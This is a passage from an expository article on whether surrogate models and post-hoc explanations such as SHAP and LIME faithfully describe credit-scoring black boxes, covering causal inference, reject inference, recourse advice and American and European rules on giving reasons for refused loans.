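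Explanation methods can disagree about the same model, as the two versions of SHAP do when features are correlated. A party with an interest in the outcome can therefore select or shape an explanation that looks favourable.

### Should people call it an explanation?

Rudin suggests calling these approximations "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of "explanations", because they show how predictions vary with the features, not how the model calculates them. ProPublica's finding would read, "COMPAS scores are higher for black defendants than for white defendants with similar records." This wording is true of the data and less likely to make a reader infer that the software has a race variable. Rudin's credit example would become, "The black box's predictions of default are higher for people who are delinquent."

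The new terms suit a surrogate trained on real applicants, where correlated features can stand in for each other. They are less suitable when the analyst has changed one feature at a time and queried the black box again. If the black box rejects an applicant but approves her once the late fee is removed from her record, the fee affects its decision about her, and "trend" is too weak a word. "Summary" is also too weak for the New York surrogate, which recovered the actual formula, although its fidelity alone could not have shown that.

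Páez defends a larger claim for simple surrogates. He compares short rule lists and small decision trees to the toy models of science, such as the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. People learn something from such models even though they leave out nearly everything. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the hardware that carries it out, and holds that a surrogate gives understanding only of the first. He calls this the "computational level", which is confusing here because it is closer to behaviour than to computation as defined above.

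Páez also holds that a good surrogate doesn't have to resemble its target in structure. In his view, how well it represents the black box depends on who is using it and for what. Someone understands the black box to the extent that she can use it, manipulate it and draw correct inferences about it. A tree can grow too large to help her do this, and he says that only user studies can determine when a tree is too large.

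Páez and Rudin use different vocabulary, but neither thinks that a surrogate describes the black box's procedure. Páez's test is harder to pass than it looks, because the same surrogate can give one person a good understanding of the model and another a poor one. A loan officer could use the surrogate based on delinquency to predict almost perfectly which applicants the lender will refuse, even though the black box uses only late fees. But an applicant who catches up on her payments while the fee is still on her latest statement would expect approval and be refused again.

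Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both skills by asking people to predict a model's output for new cases and to predict how the output would change when a case changed. They compared five kinds of explanation on text and tables, and found clear benefits in very few conditions. LIME helped with tables, and a method that compares each case with a typical example helped people predict the effect of changes. These results offer some support for the view that a surrogate can give usable understanding, but LIME is a local method, and Páez puts more trust in global ones. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, so asking applicants whether they find an explanation clear is a poor way to find out whether it works.

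The same question arises for language models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with components that are easier to interpret, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They trained these components on the model's internal activity, whereas an ordinary surrogate learns only from outputs. Even so, the replacement network chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. They could add corrections for a given prompt that made the outputs match exactly, but a forced match is not evidence that the two networks take the same steps. They therefore suppressed or strengthened activity in the original model that had appeared important in the replacement, and checked whether the output changed as predicted. It often did, though they warn that the replacement may still use different mechanisms from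 the original.

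## Why does the explanation describe the model and not the world?

A surrogate could match the black box perfectly, in both its outputs and the features it uses, and still be wrong about borrowers. The analyst fits it without repayment data, so with the same black box and applicants, she gets the same surrogate regardless of who repays.

### Two worlds with one surrogate

Suppose the invented lender ignored its black box's decisions, granted all 1,000 loans and waited to see who defaulted. Two possible results, listed below the black box's refusals, are:

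| | Delinquent (200) | Not delinquent (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box refuses | 170 (85%) | 50 (6.25%) |
| Would default in world A | 60 (30%) | 96 (12%) |
| Would default in world B | 24 (12%) | 96 (12%) |

In world A, delinquent people default two and a half times as often as the others, while in world B they default exactly as often. The analyst uses only the first row of results, so she builds the same small trees in both worlds, with the same rules and fidelity.

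A lender could easily end up in world B with this black box. It may have trained the black box on loans from a recession, when people fell behind because they were out of work. If a fault in a payment system then puts many reliable people in arrears, the black box still rejects them. Retraining it on the new borrowers would probably change the black box and therefore its surrogate, and repayments affect a surrogate only through such retraining.

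### Three claims that sound alike

Rudin's example, in which the black box "says" that delinquent people are more likely to default, is easy to hear as any of these:

- The model refuses delinquent applicants more often: P(refusal | delinquent) > P(refusal | not delinquent).
- Delinquent applicants default more often: P(default | delinquent) > P(default | not delinquent).
- Delinquency causes default: P(default | do(delinquent)) > P(default | do(not delinquent)).

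The vertical bar means "among people who are", so P(default | not delinquent) is the default rate among people who have no arrears. The do() notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets the value, leaving alone everything that isn't a consequence of the change. P(default | do(not delinquent)) is therefore the default rate there would be if someone cleared everybody's arrears.

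The claim about the model is true in both worlds, since 85 per cent is more than 6.25 per cent, but the claim about how often people default is true only in world A. Even in world A, the table can't establish whether delinquency causes default, because it doesn't show why delinquent people default more.

Suppose that 100 of the delinquent applicants in world A have lost their jobs, and 40 of the others have:

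| World A | Lost their job | Kept their job |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquent | 50 of 100 default | 10 of 100 default |
| Not delinquent | 20 of 40 default | 76 of 760 default |

Half of the borrowers who lost their jobs default, as do a tenth of those who kept them, and both rates are the same whether or not the borrowers are delinquent. The delinquent group defaults more often only because more of its members are out of work. If a charity cleared the arrears of all 200 delinquent borrowers, 100 of them would still have no job, and 60 of the 200 would still default.

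The do() probabilities come from averaging over job loss in the whole population, where 140 of the 1,000 have lost their jobs:

P(default | do(delinquent)) = 0.14 × 50% + 0.86 × 10% = 15.6%

P(default | do(not delinquent)) = 0.14 × 50% + 0.86 × 10% = 15.6%

The two are equal, so delinquency doesn't cause default in this version of world A, although it predicts default well.

This calculation assumes that people lost their jobs first and fell behind afterwards, but the opposite order could produce the same counts. If employers were dismissing people because of their credit records, clearing the arrears early enough would save jobs, and the default rate among the 200 could fall from 30 per cent to 12. The black box, the surrogate and every repayment would be the same in either case, and only the effect of clearing arrears would differ. A causal claim therefore needs information beyond even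 a complete set of repayment records.

### Why repayment records are incomplete

A lender could tell world A from world B by watching who repays. But this one lends only to the 30 of the 200 delinquent applicants that its model rates safest, so it doesn't learn whether the other 170 would have repaid.

The missing outcomes can reverse the pattern. Suppose that loan officers in world A lend to delinquent applicants only if they still have a job, and that nobody records this in the database. Of the 100 delinquent applicants who get loans, 10 default, compared with 12 per cent of other borrowers. A model trained on these records would rate delinquent applicants as slightly safer than others, and a faithful surrogate would show the same pattern.

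Real data on refused applicants are rare because they are expensive to collect. An unbiased sample requires lending to people picked at random, including high-risk applicants the lender would normally refuse, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls very costly. The lender Monedo collected such a sample with small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 per cent of the 1,967 loans Monedo approved at random went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of delinquency, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 loans it granted in the normal way.

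The researchers also simulated a lender that repeatedly approves applicants and retrains on the outcomes of those it approved. Because the simulation contained everyone's outcome, they could train one scorecard on accepted applicants only and another on all applicants. Both scorecards were boosted trees, so they fitted a linear surrogate to each, and the two surrogates had different coefficients. Each surrogate describes its own scorecard, and comparing it with that scorecard doesn't show which scorecard describes the borrowers more accurately.

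Testing a scorecard on accepted applicants has the same weakness. In the simulation, the estimated share of people accepted by the scorecard who would turn out bad was about 1.4 per cent when tested this way, but about 21 per cent when tested on a representative sample of applicants. The loss from missing outcomes was largest when the lender accepted few people, and the invented lender accepts few delinquent applicants.

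Lenders can try to guess the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues' method recovered about a quarter of the performance that the simulated scorecard had lost, and they conclude that such methods have only modest potential. They had more success estimating a scorecard's true performance by adding refused applicants to the test data, with outcomes drawn at random according to a prior estimate of each person's risk. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in estimating AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. AUC measures how well a score ranks bad loans above good ones.

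### When conditions change

Tan and colleagues compared their surrogate of a company's risk scores with a second model that they had trained on real outcomes. Both models are sums of separate effects, so the researchers could subtract one from the other, feature by feature.

Tan and colleagues compared a surrogate of Lending Club's score with a model of actual defaults, using loans made between 2007 and 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than in later years. This effect reached about 0.2 on a log-odds scale in the model of actual defaults but was much smaller in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its score as conditions changed. An imperfect surrogate could also have missed part of the effect.

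With COMPAS, prior offences had very similar effects in the two models, but sex had opposite effects. Compared with actual reoffending, the scores overestimated women's risk and underestimated men's. Anyone who took the surrogate as a description of defendants would have got the effect of sex backwards. However, only 19 per cent of the people in the data were women, and the data were probably incomplete.

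A lender that monitors only fidelity, the agreement between its surrogate and its black box, won't notice this kind of drift. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. In that range, the surrogate's fidelity (R²) was about 0.65, and its price predictions were clearly worse than the network's. In the richest tenth, which the network had never seen, fidelity was still about 0.65, but the network's typical error was 79 per cent larger and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did.

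### Testing explanations against a known truth

Eshbaugh's second experiment used data on medical insurance costs. It compared a neural network with two linear formulas that differed only in what they had learned to predict:

| Model | Trained to predict | R² on real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model | Real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | The network's predictions | 0.67 |

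The surrogate described the network well, with a fidelity of 0.92. But the ordinary linear model was better for someone who wanted to know about medical costs and could read only a linear formula.

The direction of this result is expected, because the linear formula fitted to real costs is by definition the closest one to them, at least on the data used for fitting. But the gap is surprisingly large. If both formulas were the best linear fits for the same people, a gap of 0.11 would mean that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. The network is unlikely to have missed such an easy improvement, so part of the gap may come from differences between the records used for fitting and testing.

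Nobody knows the true causes of default for certain, so real data can't be used to check whether an explanation has found them. Oxley and McVittie (2019), in *Illuminating the Black Box*, a conference presentation from the credit bureau Experian, therefore used simulated data. In each of 1,200 trials, they created a random formula for the chance of default, with up to ten features and all the interactions between pairs of them. They used it to simulate between 10,000 and 250,000 borrowers, and trained a random forest and a set of boosted trees on the data. They then used SHAP to rank the features by importance and compared that ranking with the true one.

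The models predicted default about as well as a benchmark that knew the form of the true formula. SHAP's rankings were much less reliable, matching the truth well in some trials and only weakly in others. The presentation concludes that a model plus an explainer can't be relied on to reveal "facts about the world". A lender that needs such facts should build the required structure into the model before training, for example by constraining its weights.

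SHAP may not have caused this error. Oxley and McVittie suspect that the models used correlated features as proxies for the true ones, in which case an accurate explanation of the model would still be wrong about the borrowers. They couldn't confirm this, and they found it "inconclusive" whether SHAP explains the model itself. The slides give their own opinions, not necessarily Experian's.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 81 simulated datasets and examined the causes of failure in more depth. They checked whether SHAP and LIME gave the right direction for each feature's effect and ranked the features correctly by importance. They found the true direction by changing one feature in the formula that generated the data while holding the others fixed, so the test was close to a test of causal claims.

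Both methods did well on average. But on some datasets, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. Users don't know whether their own dataset is one of these.

More accurate models had better explanations. An extra five percentage points of accuracy raised SHAP's score for direction by about 0.10 on average. Accuracy wasn't sufficient, though, because different models can predict equally well for different reasons. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, which differed in accuracy by at most three percentage points. In one dataset with 20 features, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh for another.

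Correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations worse. For example, if the invented lender's database doesn't record job loss, one model might pick up its effect through delinquency, another through card balances, and a third through recent credit applications. All three could predict default about equally well, but their surrogates would give different accounts of what makes people default.

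Wang and colleagues turn this into a check that a lender can run without knowing the truth, by comparing SHAP explanations across models. When SHAP ranked the features similarly for all ten models, its ranking also tended to be closer to the truth. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.79 for feature rankings but only 0.33 for the direction of effects. Disagreement between the models is a good reason for caution, but agreement is weaker evidence because models trained on the same accepted applicants may all be wrong in the same way.

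Researchers also often confuse the model with the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5 per cent treated the explanations as evidence about the data. In leading journals, the share was 16.1 per cent. A typical mistake is to write that a positive SHAP value means a feature increases the outcome, when it means only that the feature increased the prediction.

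### The case for learning about borrowers through a model

An accurate model presumably contains some information about the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon by studying a model of it, if they ask the right kind of question.

Their argument starts from an ideal model. If h(x) is exactly the chance of default for people with record x, then:

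P(default | delinquent) = average of h(x) over delinquent applicants

In world A, an ideal model's predictions for the 200 delinquent applicants would average 30 per cent, the true rate. A real model is only close to ideal, so the researcher has to estimate how far off its average might be.

Counting defaults would be more direct, but it takes a year or two to find out who has defaulted, while applications arrive every day. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the indirect method when inputs are plentiful and outcomes are slow or hard to measure.

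One demonstration uses a neural network that predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils. Grades run from 0 to 20. The network's average predictions are used to estimate the mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a given grade in Portuguese. These estimates are quite precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range there are few pupils, so the margin of error is wide.

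Someone who wants to learn about borrowers has to average over realistic cases. The random applicants that TREPAN generates would distort an estimate of how often delinquent people default. An auditor studying the model can still learn something from its response to an unrealistic applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, because that response is a fact about the model.

A lender that can query the black box doesn't need a surrogate for any of this, because it can average the black box's predictions directly. A surrogate adds another layer of error. It may still be useful to an outsider who has nothing else, if it agrees closely with the black box and someone has tested the black box against real repayments. Together, these two conditions limit how far the surrogate's accuracy can fall.

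However, overall accuracy isn't enough to support a claim about one group. A fifth of the invented lender's applicants are delinquent, so a model that is right about 90 per cent of all applicants could be wrong about half of the delinquent ones. The test has to be recent and cover the group in question, and it should include people the lender would normally refuse. Monedo's random approvals meet this last condition, unlike most lenders' records.

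### What a causal claim needs

With a good enough test, a lender can move from the claim about its model to the claim that delinquent people default more often. This is still only an association, which Freiesleben and colleagues place on the first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The second rung concerns what happens if someone intervenes, and the third what would have happened to a particular person if things had been different. Ordinary predictive models learn only from observed cases, so they generally support conclusions only on the first rung.

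Sometimes an explanation of the model also describes the world. Suppose the model uses job loss and has learned the correct rates. An analyst marks all 1,000 applicants as delinquent and averages the model's predictions, then marks them all as not delinquent and averages again. Both averages are 15.6 per cent, so she correctly concludes that clearing arrears would not change the default rate. This is the do() calculation from world A, applied to the model instead of the borrowers.

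If the database has no column for job loss, the same procedure gives the wrong answer. The model predicts a default risk of 30 per cent for delinquent applicants and 12 per cent for the others, so the analyst finds an "effect" of 18 percentage points, but clearing arrears wouldn't lower the risk by that much. The procedure is valid only if the other features account for every common cause of delinquency and default, and none of them is a consequence of delinquency. The model can't be used to check these conditions, so someone who knows enough about borrowers has to defend them.

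An experiment needs fewer assumptions, though few lenders would want to pay for one. A lender could pay off the arrears of a randomly chosen half of its delinquent applicants, grant loans to both halves and compare their default rates. Random assignment would spread job losses and other unrecorded factors roughly evenly between the halves.

A surrogate can still help researchers decide which experiment or causal analysis is worth doing. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that seemed to matter for restaurant survival and then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

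### Advice that changes the decision but not the risk

The difference between predicting and causing default matters most when a refused applicant asks what to do next. Recourse means changing one's circumstances so that a later decision is favourable, and a surrogate seems to show how to do this. If its rule is to refuse people who are delinquent, the applicant should, it seems, clear her arrears.

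In world A, with job loss as the cause, she could borrow from a relative, clear the arrears and get the loan, but her chance of default would stay the same. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the decision "acceptance" and a change in the real outcome "improvement". In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. An infected visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening, but she is still infected. Similarly, Oxley and McVittie warn that a declined credit applicant who acts on SHAP's reasons may improve her score without improving her credit risk.

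*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the general reason. Models learn from people as they are, and generally don't predict well once people change their features on purpose.

In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues propose a method that recommends the easiest action likely to improve the outcome itself. They compared it with two standard methods, which look for the easiest way to change the model's decision. In one test, on a partly artificial dataset about hiring programmers, the standard methods advised applicants to add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Applicants who followed this advice got through the screening, but almost none became qualified. The new method advised them to get a degree or more experience, which took more effort but did make them qualified.

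König and colleagues argue that lenders and applicants should both prefer advice of this kind. A lender that promises to honour advice that doesn't improve anything has promised to make wrong decisions. Without a promise, the advice is of little use, because the lender may have replaced its model by the time the applicant returns. In their tests, other equally accurate models often rejected people who had followed the standard advice but nearly always accepted those who had followed the new advice.

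Clearing arrears can still help some applicants. Of the 200 delinquent applicants in world A, 140 would repay the loan as they are. They need only a different decision, and clearing their arrears gets them one at no cost to the lender. But nobody can tell them apart from the 60 who would default.

Clearing arrears may also stop helping applicants get loans once many people do it. Suppose a lender in world A predicts default from delinquency alone and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15 per cent. It refuses delinquent applicants, whose predicted risk is 30 per cent, and approves the others, whose predicted risk is 12 per cent. Now suppose all 200 delinquent applicants clear their arrears with money from relatives and get their loans, and 60 of them default, the same rate as before. When the lender retrains its model, its data cover 1,000 people without arrears, of whom 156 defaulted.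 The new model predicts a 15.6 per cent risk for everyone without arrears, so the lender refuses them all, including people who have never missed a payment.

König, Fokkema and colleagues study this effect in general in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025). They call advice performatively valid if it still works after many people have followed it and the lender has refitted its model. In one experiment, they built an admissions model from real college data and made it easier for applicants to change an indicator of ability than a cause of it. The standard methods recommended changing the indicator. After the refit, the acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80 per cent for people who had followed this advice, but didn't change for those who had followed the improvement-focused advice.

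Even advice to change a real cause can fail in this way. König and colleagues construct a case in which an employer rejects only applicants with no GitHub activity, all of whom lack a degree and tend to work poorly on their own. The rejected applicants follow advice to get a degree, which makes them somewhat better qualified. But a degree is now more common among people who work poorly on their own, so it becomes a weaker sign of ability. If these applicants make up a fifth of the new training data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. The example is artificial, and in the paper's experiments, improvement-focused advice always remained valid.

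All these experiments gave the method correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have. To use the method, a lender would need at least a diagram of which features affect which, with no unrecorded common causes. Job loss in world A is a common cause that a lender's database may lack. Someone who wants to contest a refusal has less use for such a diagram, because she needs to know how the model reached its decision, even if it used a feature that causes nothing.

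## Can a surrogate give a refused applicant what the law requires?

A law could require the reasons for a refusal to be true of the lender's decision or true of the applicant. In the version of world A where job loss causes both arrears and default, "we refused you because you are delinquent" can be an accurate account of the decision, even though most delinquent applicants would repay and clearing the arrears wouldn't affect whether they repay. American law requires an accurate account of the decision. European law does too, but also lets the applicant argue about her own creditworthiness.

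### What American lenders have to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Under amendments passed in 1976, a lender that rejects an application, closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit must give the applicant specific reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and telling her that she didn't reach the qualifying score is not enough.

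The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets this rule in its *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored and may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to tell her so, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. In one of the bureau's examples, which is close to Rudin's, a lender that refuses someone because of delinquent credit obligations must give that as the reason.

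A lender would therefore comply with the rule only by citing factors that its model used, whether or not those factors predict default.

The rule doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can give the reason as "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". In the earlier example of a black box that predicts the lowest risk for people with four credit cards, an applicant with one card and an applicant with six could both receive the reason "number of credit cards", and neither would know whether they had too few or too many.

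Lenders also have some choice in how they select the reasons. The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below an average, but one uses the average of applicants who only just passed and the other uses the average of all applicants. With invented points for one refused applicant, they give:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
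|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Card balances | 15 | 30 | 15 | 34 | 19 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 20 | 35 | 25 |

A lender that gives an applicant two reasons for refusal would name length of credit history and card balances by one method, and payment history and length of credit history by the other. Both answers accurately describe the same scorecard. They differ because the two methods compare the applicant with different people.

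For a scorecard, interventional SHAP gives these same shortfalls with the sign reversed if the analyst fills in unknown features from the same comparison group. A random forest has no points for each factor, so a lender that uses one can't apply either method directly. The interpretation allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar", but it includes no test for similarity when there are no points to compare.

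### The two circulars on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) concerned lenders whose algorithms are so complex that they can't accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. In the bureau's view, these lenders have the same duty as any other, they may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model is no defence.

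In an endnote that covers surrogates, the bureau said that post-hoc explanations approximate models and that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". It didn't set a level of fidelity or describe a test.

Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, was about the bureau's sample refusal form, which has a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB (2024) told lenders not to tick the nearest reason if it wasn't the real one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

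A surrogate can make the same mistake as the checklist, because it can only name features the analyst gave it. If the black box uses the applicant's profession but the surrogate has only her income, the surrogate will probably attribute the refusal to income. Grouping dozens of features under a heading such as "spending behaviour" makes a surrogate easier to read but may give the applicant a reason that is too vague.

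Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's main complaint in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), one that businesses often make, was that such guidance adds to the burden of compliance without going through the formal rulemaking process. It also said it was reducing enforcement and so had less need of guidance. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but its web page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now contains only a notice that the content has been archived.

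Withdrawing the circulars affects the duty to give reasons less than it might seem, because they were statements of policy and never imposed requirements of their own. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, points out that the Act, the regulation and the official interpretations did not change, and it advises consumer lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning in court (NCLC, 2025). The withdrawal notice contains no specific criticism of either circular. The passage about ticking the "closest identifiable factor" comes from the CFPB's appendix to Regulation B, which is still in place. Lenders no longer face a regulator that has announced it will check their approximations, but state attorneys general, banking regulators and applicants can still bring cases.

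The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, none of the three main changes concerns refusal notices. One removes the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, meaning a policy that appears neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. This affects the use of surrogates in discrimination cases, because a surrogate like ProPublica's, which shows that scores differ by race among people with similar records, is most useful for a claim of disparate impact. A claim that the lender deliberately used race needs evidence about the model's inputs or the lender's intentions, which a close match between the surrogate's outputs and the model's can't provide.

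### Would a surrogate's reasons be accurate enough?

The surrogate that used delinquency to copy a black box based on late fees would fail the American test, because a notice based on it would list a factor that the black box never scored. Conditional SHAP can fail in the same way, because it can assign a contribution to a feature that the black box doesn't use.

Some lenders score applicants with a model and then have a loan officer review those who pass. If the officer refuses an applicant, the official interpretation requires the reasons to come from the officer's review. A surrogate fitted to the lender's final decisions would mix the two stages and might attribute the officer's refusal to the model.

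A lender can avoid many of these errors by using the surrogate only to suggest reasons, then testing each one by removing it from the applicant's record and querying the black box again. This test would expose the late-fee error.

Checking one factor at a time doesn't always work. Suppose a black box follows Tree 2's rules exactly, refusing anyone who is delinquent and anyone with both high card balances and many recent applications. An applicant with all three problems would still be refused if she only cleared her arrears or only paid down her cards. A lender that tested each factor separately would conclude that none of them mattered. It has to test combinations too, and with 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A computer can test these easily, but if several combinations reverse the refusal, the lender still has to decide which one contains the "principal" reasons.

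### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, the person affected can ask for human review, give her point of view and contest the decision. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Credit agencies could once get round this by replying that they only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, the main German credit agency (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

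The SCHUFA judgment didn't settle what the information has to contain, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the disagreement. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought applicants should get both the general weights of the factors and the reasons for their own result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only the general weights, and an Austrian court took a similar position. Like global surrogates, general weights can miss what decided an individual case.

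The Court of Justice gave a fuller answer in February 2025, in a case against the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

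"Actually applied" is close to the American wording, and it creates the same difficulty for a surrogate that gets the right outputs from the wrong features. But the Court's suggestion about different data doesn't require a surrogate, because the agency can change the customer's record, run it through the real model and report the result.

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have also had rights under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which each member state must write into its own law. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the model's decisions. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. Górski notes that it is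 still unclear what "logic" covers. It could mean anything from a list of the data used to a full set of formulas.

The directive also limits what the lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires the lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. An applicant can't tell whether a lender has complied unless she knows which features its model used. If the model uses her contacts on a social network but the surrogate attributes the result to her income, the explanation will hide the violation from her.

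Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides it. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans but too broad as a general rule. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, for example, so Article 86 may still help a mortgage applicant whose refusal wasn't fully automated and so also falls outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

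### When is a refusal wrong?

European applicants have a right to contest a decision, but the law doesn't define what would show that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König try to supply a definition in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). Recourse means accepting the refusal and looking for a change that would reverse it, whereas contestation means showing that the lender should have approved the applicant as she is.

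They compare three decisions about the same person:

- ideal: lend if y = 1
- warranted: lend if p(x) > τ
- actual: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't, and τ is the lowest chance of repayment that the lender accepts. Her true record is x, and p(x) is the true chance that someone with that record repays. The lender has only x̃, the record in its files, and p̂, the model's estimate of p. A refusal is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the ideal decision and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the warranted one.

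The lender in world A that predicts default from delinquency alone refuses anyone whose risk is above 15 per cent, so τ is 0.85. It refuses all 200 delinquent applicants, 140 of whom would have repaid. Although those 140 refusals are normatively wrong, none is epistemically wrong, because 30 per cent of delinquent applicants do default and the model's estimate is therefore correct for the one feature it has. Any of the 140 applicants could check the model and her file and find no mistake.

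These definitions measure lenders against their own standards. The paper leaves aside complaints that a 15 per cent cut-off is too strict or that the default rates reflect past discrimination.

### Errors somewhere near the applicant

A strange explanation doesn't show that a refusal was wrong, though people often hope to find mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example using 1,000 German credit records and a decision tree that they allowed to grow without limit. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money helped. This looks like an error, and the tree was a poor model, right about 68 per cent of the time when 70 per cent of the applicants were good risks. Even so, the tree might have been right to refuse the smaller loan and wrong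 to approve the larger one.

The paper proves the general point with a small artificial model. Each applicant has a single feature, which equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is twice the feature up to 0.5 and then falls back towards zero:

| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Warranted decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
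| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 could use a counterfactual explanation to show that the model approves someone almost identical to her. If similar people deserve the same answer, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong. Here the mistake is the other person's approval, and a lender that corrected it would refuse them both.

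For the applicant at 0.60, LIME would show that a better chance of repaying lowers her score. This explanation is faithful to the model around that point, and it proves that some of the model's estimates are wrong. The model still correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. A LIME explanation can therefore reveal a wrong estimate even when every nearby decision is right.

Even that much requires LIME to fit well. Suppose risk estimates ought to rise with some feature, but LIME's line falls. No rising curve can be closer to a falling line than a flat line is, and the flat line's average squared distance from LIME's line is the squared slope times the variance of the feature among the imaginary applicants. If LIME's average squared error is smaller than this, the black box can't be rising everywhere in the neighbourhood, so it must be wrong somewhere. If the error is larger, the odd slope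 may come from the surrogate and not from the model.

The argument about anchors is less convincing. The paper considers an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb, such as one that people with good savings should get long loans, and concludes that this too shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. But if the rule is sufficient and the applicant meets its conditions, the lender should have approved her, so the error is in her own case. The paper's counterexample avoids this because the applicant is at 0.55 and the rule covers only people below 0.5. Still, the anchor adds nothing to her case, since she needs only the refusal and the rule. The difficult part is proving that the rule has no exceptions.

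### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

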